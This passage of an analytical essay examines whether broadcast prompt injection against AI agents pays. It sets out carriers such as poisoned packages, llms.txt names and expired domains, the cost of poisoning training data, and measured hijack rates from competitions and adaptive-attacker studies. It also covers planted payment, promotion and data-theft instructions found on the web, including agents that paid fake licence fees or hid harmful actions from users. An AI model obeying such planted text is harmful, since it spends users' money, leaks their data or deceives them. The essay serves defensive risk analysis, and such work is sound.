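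PromptMink's operators published more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, but ReversingLabs found only two projects that had adopted one. An agent built the first project, and Claude Opus co-authored the change that added the package to the second. There were probably other victims, since private projects leave no public trace. The agents in these cases were persuaded to use a package rather than commanded to, and the harm came from ordinary malware. Injected instructions could spread by the same route, but PromptMink doesn't show that agents would obey them.

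Documentation can also send agents to names that nobody owns. Schneier on Security recounts an experiment in which researchers registered unclaimed names from companies' llms.txt files. About 2 percent of the 6,214 domains scanned pointed to such a name. The first response came four minutes after the researchers' packages went live, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. The packages recorded which programs had started each installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. The researchers also found that someone had already used one such name to distribute real malware.

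npm itself had a similar weakness. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that the system decided who could publish a package by checking a repository's name rather than its permanent identity number. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages open to takeover before GitHub released a fix in October. Together they had more than 10 million downloads, an average of under 7,000 each if the total was close to 10 million, so most were probably far less attractive to attackers than the total suggests.

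Text planted in most llms.txt files would also reach few agents. The marketing software company Ahrefs examined the logs of 137,000 sites and reported that 97% of llms.txt files are never read (*97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)*). Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) counted 584,107 of these files and found prompt injections in a few. If the share of unread files were the same there, only about 17,500 of them would have had any reader. An attacker would have to find one of the few files that agents use, or a name that such a file mentions.

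*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports a further case, which did involve instructions to an agent. The company Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. The company stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't work out how the file had got there. The file may have come from a broadcast or from someone who had targeted that customer.

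### What it costs to poison a dataset

Research on training-time poisoning provides some of the few known prices for placing text where machines will read it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied large image datasets that consist of links and captions. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the pictures from the original websites, and some of those websites' domain names had expired. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of a dataset such as LAION-400M by spending $60 on expired domains. That is about 40,000 images, at roughly a seventh of a cent each.

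They also considered Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit before volunteers undo it, the edit stays in the snapshot for everyone who downloads it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the models they trained on larger datasets took about as many poisoned documents to compromise as those trained on smaller ones. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not reliably enough. Until then, it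 was natural to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made larger datasets more expensive to poison.

None of these figures should be used as a success rate for prompt injection. The 250 documents are the amount added to one model's training data, whereas p concerns reads by agents at work, and a single document could be read thousands of times. The 0.01 percent is a share of a dataset's contents, which the 2023 team could calculate without getting any agent to act. Souly and colleagues inserted the documents into their own training data, so their result also excludes the cost of placing them.

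The $60 figure helps estimate the cost of placement. An agent that follows a link in an old dataset to an expired domain will receive whatever the new owner has put there, just as a training program would. But each link only gives the text a chance of being read, and we can't infer from the price how many agents will follow it.

### From downloads to eligible reads

Many carriers have a public download count, but it is an unreliable estimate of N. A package registry typically counts each time its server sends a file. Many of these downloads come from build servers, which test a project each time someone changes the code and often download its packages again. Mirrors also copy packages in bulk for later use, and security companies download new packages to inspect them.

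Even an unknown package can collect downloads quickly. Sophos, a security company, describes a test in which Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it in the hour or so it was available. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to analyse them. The malicious code ran on the scanner, but a planted instruction would have had an effect there only if the scanner used a language model that could act on it.

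Repeat installs inflate the count further, since one developer may download the same package many times. Caches can lower it, since a company may download a package once and then supply hundreds of machines from its own copy, none of which appear in the public total.

Even when an agent installs a package, it may not read the text. Adebayo reports Bloom's figures as 0.3 to 1.2 packages per agent per day, and close to 350 a month on a developer's machine. These are a vendor's figures from its own customers, published in a contributed article. They count only packages that agents install directly, each of which can bring in many dependencies. An agent has little reason to open a dependency's documentation. Malware in a dependency could still run, but an injection in its README would probably go unread.

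Of the agents that Spira and colleagues tested, Gemini CLI and Cline opened the README file on their own after fetching a repository, while Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat generally needed another question from the user, such as how to run the project. If a user of one of those three fetched the project and then closed the assistant, the fetch would usually have counted as a download without the agent having read the file.

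No published figure seems to cover all these steps, so the following shares are assumptions. Suppose a package has 100,000 downloads, and build servers, mirrors and scanners account for 70 percent of them. Agents carry out 40 percent of the remaining 30,000, and in a quarter of those 12,000 cases the agent reads the file with the payload, which gives 3,000 reads. If one in ten is eligible, as in the running example, there are 300 eligible reads. Treating every download as a read would give 10,000. At the example's other rates, the attacker would earn $120 instead of $4,000.

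The correction can also favour the attacker. An agent that downloaded jqwik once could read the hidden line in its test output dozens of times. Build servers also matter more if a company runs agents on them. An analyst has to work out what makes an agent see the text, which depends on where in the carrier the attacker put it.

### The running example with other carriers

The table below varies the placement cost and the number of reads in the running example and keeps average revenue at four cents per read. All values are assumptions.

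| Carrier | Placement cost | Reads | Cost per read | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure web page | $100 | 500 | 20 cents | $20 | −$80 |
| Original example | $5,000 | 100,000 | 5 cents | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Popular package, after a break-in | $150,000 | 2,000,000 | 7.5 cents | $80,000 | −$70,000 |
| Invented name for a popular project | $500 | 20,000 | 2.5 cents | $800 | $300 |

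The popular package gets 4,000 times as many reads as the obscure page but loses far more money. It would be profitable if the break-in cost less than $80,000, which a cheap method like the one used at Cline could make possible. The obscure page could also become profitable if the attacker made many copies. If writing the payload cost $95 of the $100 and each page cost only $5, every extra page would add $15 of profit, and the attacker would make money overall from the seventh page on. This assumes that each new page gets its own 500 reads, which the Ahrefs figures make doubtful.

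The invented name makes money because it gets a share of a popular project's traffic at close to the price of an obscure page. The 20,000 reads could come from 200,000 requests for the project, if one in ten went to the invented name instead. The profit might be higher, since most agents that fetch code can also run commands, so more than a tenth of the reads may be eligible. If half were, the revenue would be $4,000.

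The two million reads for the popular package are the least realistic number in the table. If only 3 percent of downloads lead to a read, as in the calculation above, they would require about 67 million downloads. A package with that many downloads in a month would be among the more popular ones, and the payload would have to stay in it for the whole month. The malicious version of Cline lasted eight hours. In eight hours, the popular package would provide about 22,000 reads, worth less than $900.

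## How often agents obey a planted instruction

In the running example, agents carry out the payload in an assumed 1 percent of eligible reads, but the attacker needs 1.25 percent to break even. Published success rates range from zero to more than 70 percent. Some of that variation is due to the models, but much of it is due to how much the attackers knew about the victim's task and how many tries they had. A broadcast attacker knows little about the task and can't revise the text for each reader, so most published rates can't be used in the profit equation without adjustment.

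### Instructions found on real web pages

Khodayari and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles an agent coming across a planted text by chance. They randomly sampled 100 different instructions from those they had found on the web, and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of the request for a summary.

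Plain text is the page with its code removed. HTML keeps that code, including comments and styling that a visitor never sees. The raw response also includes the technical headers that the server sends with the page. A snapshot is an outline of the page as a browser displays it.

| Format | Model followed the instruction | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
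| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute this to the HTML code, which shows where an instruction was hidden. A sentence inside a comment or in invisible type looks suspicious in HTML, but in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. The assistant in the swimming pool example read its page as plain text, the format in which models obeyed most often.

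The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some runs failed. These formats are much longer than the text alone, and many pages exceeded a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. Runs that stopped with an error count as not obeying, but they don't show that the model resisted, and a model with a larger window might have obeyed. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate to about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for raw responses. That correction may be too small, because the small models handled long inputs worst and also obeyed most often. But even if all the failed runs would have obeyed at 8 percent, the small models' rate on plain text, HTML would reach only 2.7 percent and raw responses 2.3 percent. Both are still below the rate for plain text, so the format probably does matter.

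Across all formats, models with up to 8 billion parameters obeyed the planted instruction in 4.2 percent of runs. The rate was 0.6 percent for medium-sized models, 1.2 percent for those with 70 billion parameters or more, and 0.6 percent for two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The closed-model rate comes from five successes in 800 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 percent. In the running example, the attacker would lose $4,200 at the bottom of that range and make $1,000 at the top.

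The models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent, which is slightly above the break-even rate. But that average gives equal weight to four formats and 13 models, and no real population of agents has that mix. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote, and a model that follows a web page's instruction to answer in German might still refuse an instruction to make a payment. Khodayari and colleagues note that full agents with other tasks could be either more or less susceptible.

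### Attackers who can see the conversation

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, measured harmful actions directly in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts, about 3.2 percent, succeeded.

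Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through a job, such as sorting a user's email. The participant wrote the text for one spot that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a marketing email or a code comment, and the agent then took its next turn. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it.

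Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5 percent of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5 percent. Attempts succeeded 4.82 percent of the time against agents that used tools such as shopping or banking functions, 3.13 percent against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.51 percent against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding rate was lowest because they built those scenarios from real transcripts, which may look more like the material in the models' safety training. If so, tests in simulated settings may overstate how often agents obey planted instructions in real use.

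Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could watch the agent respond before trying again. A broadcast attacker has none of this information about the agents that will read the text. The organisers had also turned off the vendors' filters and, for most models, step-by-step reasoning, which may help models resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for a single attempt.

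Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but nearly half of those didn't count toward the 8.5 percent bound because its answer to the user failed the concealment test. A thief who only needs a payment to go through may not care what the agent says afterwards, although a warned user has a better chance of reversing the payment. The rates also average over every attempt, including beginners' guesses. A broadcast attacker can test many payloads and publish only the best one, which may succeed more often than the bound for a typical attempt.

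### Fixed templates and adaptive attackers

Early tests of prompt injection used fixed payloads, which researchers wrote in advance and reused unchanged. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these payloads had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Even payloads that succeeded in the Gray Swan competition work less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

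An adaptive attacker, which revises its payload after each failure, succeeds much more often than one that uses a fixed template. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on AgentDyn, a set of 560 test cases in which agents shop, manage code repositories and run everyday errands. A standard fixed template never succeeded against GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.6-flash or three other recent models. The researchers then trained a small open model to write payloads, rewarding it for each one that worked. They started it on an easy target and moved it to harder ones, because an attacker that always fails has nothing to learn from. On a single try, the trained attacker succeeded 6.6 percent of the time against Gemini-3.6-flash, 21.4 percent against GPT-6-Luna and 71.4 percent against DeepSeek-v4-flash. They had not trained it against any of these three models, and it had never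 succeeded against them before training.

The attacking model has only 4 billion parameters, so it is cheap to run, but training it against an expensive target is costly. The team could not afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. The attacker from the previous stage succeeded against that model on 2.9 percent of tries. The training expense is part of the placement cost, F, in the profit equation, and an attacker can spread it over several carriers.

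Kurakin and colleagues used a team of AI agents that shared notes while searching for a payload that worked. Every model they attacked was less resistant when the attacking agents used a more capable model. They chose payloads that requested harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, to separate a model's willingness to take outside orders from its ability to recognise harm. Their results therefore apply most directly to payloads that ask for something innocuous, since a model that would log a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send the stranger money.

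Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to a review of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 percent of the time, down from 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed into the chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but the model did worse when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as broadcast injections do.

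These tests use different tasks and attackers, so rates of 0.41 percent for one company's model and 21.4 percent for another's don't show that the first is fifty times safer. Repeated tests under the same conditions would make the models easier to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan has rerun its competition through August 2026, and describes a larger contest against agents as companies deploy them.

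If a template fails in all 560 independent cases, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, which would bring in $2,000 in the running example. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 failures in a row. Few benchmarks have that many cases, although a popular carrier can easily have that many readers.

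### One payload for many tasks

The attacker may have used an adaptive method to find the wording of a broadcast payload, but once it is published, every agent reads the same words, whatever its user asked for. The success rate in the profit equation, p, is the average over all those reads. Because eligibility depends only on permissions, p must include the many cases in which an agent has the right permissions but is working on a task unrelated to the payload.

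In the study by Yin and colleagues, the attacker saw the user's request and wrote a new payload for each case, so the study did not measure this average. The competition's main figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, and participants wrote those attempts for tasks they could see. Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, which depends heavily on the number of attempts. Only about 60 of 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but they covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results.

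These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose testers try ten payloads on each of ten tasks. In one set of results, each payload works on a single task, and each on a different one. Ten percent of attempts succeed and every task is vulnerable to some payload, but no payload works on more than 10 percent of tasks. In another set, one payload works on four tasks and the other nine never work. Only 4 percent of attempts succeed, and only four tasks are vulnerable. The second set is much better for a broadcast attacker, even though it looks safer by both measures, because the attacker can publish the one payload that works on 40 percent of tasks.

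The competition offers some evidence that such general payloads exist. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But participants adjusted the wording for each scenario, and the researchers found the family by looking only at successful attacks, so its failure rate is unknown. Chance also contributed to the successes, since many attacks that had worked failed when the researchers repeated them on the same models. An attacker who picks a payload because it worked once will therefore tend to overestimate how often it works.

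*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to those a broadcast attacker faces. In its 90 cases, an attacker plants text before the agent starts work, knowing what kinds of decision the text might influence but not the user's exact request. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute contains a request for a refund of $1,074.99 when the platform's record allows $899.99. These attacks succeeded 17.0 percent of the time on average across five models, from 11.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. Each user request indicated which record or rule should settle the matter, which gave the agents some help.

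Zhang and colleagues paired every planted text with a task that led the agent to the relevant decision, which a real attacker can't arrange. If only one eligible read in 20 involved such a decision, and the payload did nothing in the rest, the success rate would fall from 17 percent to 0.85 percent, which is below break-even. The one-in-20 figure is an assumption, and these studies didn't measure the actual share.

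The attacker can improve the odds by choosing a carrier whose readers mostly want the same thing. Almost everyone who fetches a software project wants to install or run it. When Spira and colleagues tested invented repository names, the five assistants carried out the payload in 35 of the 61 trials (57 percent) in which they had fetched the false repository. Those tests covered a single project, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. If it did, the attacker in the running example would recover the $5,000 after about 220 eligible reads. A page about a town's swimming pool also attracts questions that resemble one another, but most of them give an agent no reason to run a program or move money.

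### Repeated reads

*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, concludes that the main danger of indirect prompt injection lies in persistence and scale rather than in the success of any one attempt. The usual way to calculate the effect of repetition starts from the chance that a read fails, which is 1 − p. If the reads are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

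1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1 percent, an agent that reads the payload 100 times has a 63 percent chance of obeying at least once. Across the 10,000 eligible reads in the running example, at least one hijack is practically certain, but the attacker needs 125 to break even.

The formula's figure is too high when some agents are consistently more likely to obey than others, because agents that refuse the first time are more likely than average to refuse again. If 1 percent of agents always obey and the rest never do, as in the earlier example of repeated reads, an agent picked at random is no more likely to obey in 100 reads than in one. Real agents are less extreme, but any lasting difference between them makes the true figure lower than the formula's.

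Yin and colleagues gave their trained attacker ten tries at each test case and counted the cases in which at least one try worked.

| Target model | Success on one try | At least one success in ten, measured | At least one in ten, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% | 87% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 91% |

For all three models, ten tries compromised only 2.2 to 2.5 times as many cases as one try. Each try used a newly written payload. An agent that rereads an unchanged page sees the same payload each time, so rereading probably increases compromises by even less.

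Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern over more attempts. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attack on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent, a level the formula would put at eight attempts. Safeguards reduced the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1 percent, and in a restricted coding environment none of the 200 attempts worked. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker, but much less than they would if each attempt were independent, and in some settings they may not help at all.

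In the running example, this reduces the earnings of an attacker who can collect from each agent only once. Suppose again that the 100,000 reads come from 10,000 agents that read the page ten times each. If an agent's ten reads are worth 2.5 independent reads, as in the best of Yin and colleagues' results, the attacker hijacks 25 different agents instead of 100 and earns $1,000 instead of $4,000. The expected number of obedient reads is still 100, but most come from agents the attacker has already robbed.

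### The measured rates in the running example

The next table applies several of the measured rates to the running example, which still assumes 10,000 eligible reads, an average payout of $40 per hijack and a placement cost of $5,000.

| Measurement | Success rate | Revenue | Profit | Written for a known task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template against GPT-6-Luna (Yin and colleagues) | 0% | $0 | −$5,000 | No |
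| Competition, Claude Opus 4.5 (Dziemian and colleagues) | 0.5% | $2,000 | −$3,000 | Yes |
| Real web instructions, two closed models (Khodayari and colleagues) | 0.6% | $2,400 | −$2,600 | No |
| Competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro (Dziemian and colleagues) | 8.5% | $34,000 | $29,000 | Yes |
| Text planted in advance, five models (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.0% | $68,000 | $63,000 | For a type of decision |
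| Trained attacker against GPT-6-Luna (Yin and colleagues) | 21.4% | $85,600 | $80,600 | Yes |

If every eligible reader were as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5, a payload no better than the average competition entry would lose money on a carrier that cost more than $2,000, even if it somehow suited each reader's task as well as the entries did. An exceptional payload or a cheaper carrier might still make a profit.

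The $34,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an estimate of how profitable the same carrier could be if all its readers used a weak model and the attacker could tailor the text to each of them. A broadcast attacker can't tailor the text, and the model dates from 2025. A fixed payload would need to keep about 15 percent of the tailored success rate to break even, and none of these studies shows whether it would.

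Real readers would also use a mixture of models. If 90 percent of eligible reads came from a strong model that obeyed 0.5 percent of the time, and 10 percent from a weak model that obeyed 8.5 percent of the time, the average rate would be 1.3 percent. The attacker would then earn $5,200, for a profit of $200, and about 35 percent of the hijacks would come from the strong model.

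## What attackers earn, and what planted instructions ask for

The running example assumes that a hijacked agent earns the attacker $40 on average. No published study seems to have measured the payout from a real campaign. The payout depends mostly on what the agent is instructed to do. The attacker profits at once if the agent sends money, but still has to turn a stolen password into money. Few of the planted instructions that researchers have found on the open web are meant to obtain money or passwords.

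### From obedience to money

The most direct way for an attacker to earn money is to get the agent to pay them. The agent needs an account or a wallet, and permission to spend from it without asking the user. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a web page built to exploit such agents. The page posed as documentation for a Python library, and its operators had manipulated search results to put it at the top in searches for that library. Hidden text presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and the page then displayed a fake licence key.

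Zscaler, a security company, gave a test agent a browser and a payment tool and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was at risk. The agent also had no spending limit, which is one of the main obstacles an attacker would meet.

A $3 fee also earns very little. In the running example, 100 hijacks would bring in $300 even if every payment went through, and the attacker would need a success rate of 16.7 percent to recover the $5,000 placement cost. The scheme could still make money on a cheaper carrier, such as a domain name and a free code repository, which may cost well under $300. But a page like that would be unlikely to get the example's 100,000 reads.

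An attacker who demands more earns more from each success but probably succeeds less often. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes two websites with hidden instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. One payment of that size equals about 1,667 of the $3 fees, but presumably few users let an agent spend $5,000 without approval. The payment company may also freeze the receiving account or refund the victim.

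Nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer in the same way, and some agents control large wallets. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes the theft of tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The thief used a message on X to trick two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into making the transfer. Because the thief chose this wallet, the theft shows how much one agent can be worth to an attacker but is weak evidence of what the average agent reading a public page is worth.

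Stolen credentials take more steps to turn into money. The agent has to find a password or key and send it to the attacker, who has to use it before the owner changes it. Emptying a bank account also requires accomplices, so Herley counts an attack as a failure if it yields a banking password but no irreversible transfer (*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*). A thief with a key to a cloud service can avoid the bank by using the service or reselling access to it, but only until the owner notices the bill.

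An agent with a terminal can also run programs for the attacker, such as cryptocurrency miners. Many coding agents work in temporary environments that are deleted when the task ends, which stops the mining. A miner might run longer on a laptop, but an ordinary laptop mines very little. If each machine earned 25 cents a day for a week, 100 hijacks would bring in $175. Those figures are assumptions, because there seem to be no published prices for computing power or credentials taken from hijacked agents.

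Instructions to promote a product require the least from the agent. A shopping assistant can repeat a planted recommendation without permission to spend money, so the attack can work on nearly every read. The attacker earns money through ordinary sales and has nothing to launder. But the user has to accept the recommendation and buy. Suppose one read in 100 changes a recommendation, one changed recommendation in 20 leads to a sale, and a sale earns the seller $20. The text then earns one cent per read, a quarter of what the running example assumes. A shop that adds the text to its own page pays almost nothing for placement, so one cent per read may be plenty.

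*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind in a simulated online shop. The researchers ran two browsing agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and put payloads only where ordinary participants can write, such as product reviews and sellers' descriptions. Success rates ranged from 42 to 69 percent across the four combinations of agent and model. Attacks that harmed sellers, such as biased reviews and manipulated ratings, succeeded most often. Attacks on the shopper succeeded about half the time and usually left the shopping task intact, so the shopper might not notice. These rates are high partly because the researchers paired every payload with a suitable shopping task.

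Whether a promotional payload works also depends on what else the agent reads. Zscaler found a second site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text declaring it the authoritative address. When Zscaler showed the official site alongside the fake one, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared with other pages that did not include the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page.

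### Finding the hijacks worth pursuing

A broadcast attacker can collect hijacks cheaply and still be unable to afford to use them. In Herley's model, attacking a viable target yields a net gain G, while attacking any other target costs C and yields nothing. If a share d of the targets is viable, attacking all of them is profitable on average only when:

d > C / (G + C)

If one target in 100 is viable, a success has to earn 99 times as much as a failure costs.

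For a broadcast injection, C is the cost of the work that follows a hijack, such as reading stolen files or testing a password. In the running example, suppose this labour costs $20 per hijack. Twenty of the 100 hijacks yield $200 each, so the attacker spends $2,000 to earn $4,000, before counting the placement cost. If only five hijacks yielded $200, the attacker would spend the same $2,000 to earn $1,000.

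An attacker in that position has to guess which hijacks are worth the effort, and guessing gets harder as good targets get rarer. In Herley's example, a success earns the attacker nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If one target in ten is viable, the most profitable plan is to attack 82 percent of the viable targets and 18 percent of the others. If one in 100 is viable, those shares fall to 34 percent and about 1 percent. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

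Herley argues that scammers send far-fetched emails about fortunes in Nigeria because every reply takes them a lot of time, and an implausible story puts off all but the most gullible people. A payload that requests a payment sorts agents in a similar way, since an agent without a wallet can't pay and the attacker loses nothing when it fails. Promotion also needs no sorting by the attacker, but stolen credentials have to be sorted, which makes them a poor match for an attacker who knows nothing about the victims.

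Automation could make hijacks cheaper to examine. Carlini and colleagues predicted that language models would take over searching each victim's data for something valuable, and Google reports that attackers have begun automating their operations with AI agents. If a model could examine a hijack for 50 cents instead of $20, the break-even share of viable hijacks would fall from 10 percent to 0.25 percent. The attacker with five viable hijacks in 100 would then earn $1,000 after spending $50 to examine them all. But that wouldn't cover a $5,000 placement cost, and the attacker would still have to pay the accomplices who move stolen money.

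### A census of planted instructions

The 100 instructions that Khodayari and colleagues tested on 13 models came from their census of the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, but the researchers confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for an AI system. Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of these, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million searched.

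| Objective | Confirmed instances | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random or endless output |
| Protect content | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal details or train on the text |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | Include a telltale word in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Abandon the current task |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | Recommend, cite or praise something |
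| Steal data | 13 | Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

Some instances count toward more than one objective. The categories do not include payment fraud. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine sought only the developer's standing instructions and four sought other secrets.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 80.6 percent of the instructions. Another 17.6 percent came from people who supplied content to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 percent came from users who left content such as comments. Many operators were defending their content against automated copying. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but they also found that its main targets were crawlers and scrapers, so much of it may be defensive too. An operator earns nothing when a scraper follows an instruction to output random numbers.

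The researchers grouped instructions that differed only in details into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95 percent of instances. The most common, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. A request for a story appeared on the second-largest number of pages, 1,463, but on only two hosts. Because one person who adds a line to every page of a large site can create more instances than hundreds of separate authors, the counts are a poor measure of the number of attackers.

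Most of these instructions would also reach few agents. About half were in the technical headers, which agents given only the page's text don't receive. Planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million.

Among the requests with an obvious commercial purpose, promotion outnumbers data theft by more than 100 to one. This fits the ways attackers can make money, since promotion needs no special permission or accomplices. The 1,521 instances include 1,040 that promote a product or other content, 502 that demand positive reviews and 48 that recommend a job applicant.

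Google's scan, published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl and found a similar mixture of pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search manipulation and attempts to keep agents away. It found only a few attempts at data theft, and one that Google showed was a website author's experiment. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. But Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google did not estimate how common planted instructions are, so this could be growth from a very small number. Some commands would have deleted a user's files, which earns the attacker nothing, and Google thought they were unlikely to succeed.

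### Payment requests on live pages

Unit 42 found more requests for money. Four of the 12 cases it published in March 2026 tried to make an agent pay. The payments were the $5,000 transfer, a paid subscription, a donation, and the purchase of $45 running shoes. Across all its detections, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6 percent) and data destruction (14.2 percent). Unit 42 gave shares rather than totals, so its figures don't show how many payment requests exist.

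Unit 42 also described an advertisement for military-style glasses, which it considers a scam. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unlike stealing from agents one at a time, this scheme would require only one agent at an advertising company to follow the instructions, and the income would come from all the people who then saw the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a reviewer in actual use.

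Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes payloads found by another security company, Forcepoint. Two of them, a complete set of PayPal instructions and a donation link in a page's metadata, closely resemble two of Unit 42's cases and may come from the same pages. A third looked like a test of which AI systems would follow planted instructions. An attacker might run such a test before paying for a better carrier. The reports by Unit 42 and Zscaler certainly overlap, because the running-shoe site is one of ten that Zscaler connected to the operators of the $3 licence scam. Adding up the cases in these reports would therefore overstate the number of attackers.

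| Report | Material searched | Main blind spots | Victim or payment confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half a Common Crawl snapshot, plus two server indexes | Pages behind logins, text shown only to agents, images, unfamiliar or non-English wording | No |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Most social media, unfamiliar wording | No |
| Unit 42 | The company's own monitoring of the web | Whether agents obeyed | No |
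| Zscaler | Two campaigns and related sites | How many agents visited or paid | No |

Zscaler came closest to finding a payment. The cryptocurrency address on the licence page had received money, but in larger amounts than the fee, and the company suspects that the owner had used the address in earlier attacks. Even a payment that matched the fee could have come from a human developer, because the page showed them the same offer. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated entry, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support this, because the company saw agents make payments only in its sandbox.

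### Unprofitable or unseen

The known attacks may be crude because planting instructions is not yet profitable, or because researchers can't see the profitable attacks.

The census fits the first explanation. A broadcast payload has to be somewhere that strangers' agents can read it, and researchers' crawlers can usually read those places too. If stealing secrets this way were a good business, a search of 1.2 billion addresses should have turned up more than a handful of attempts. Attackers should also expect poor profits because few agents obey, many can't spend money, and stolen credentials take further work to profit from. Google nevertheless expects attacks to increase now that agents are more capable.

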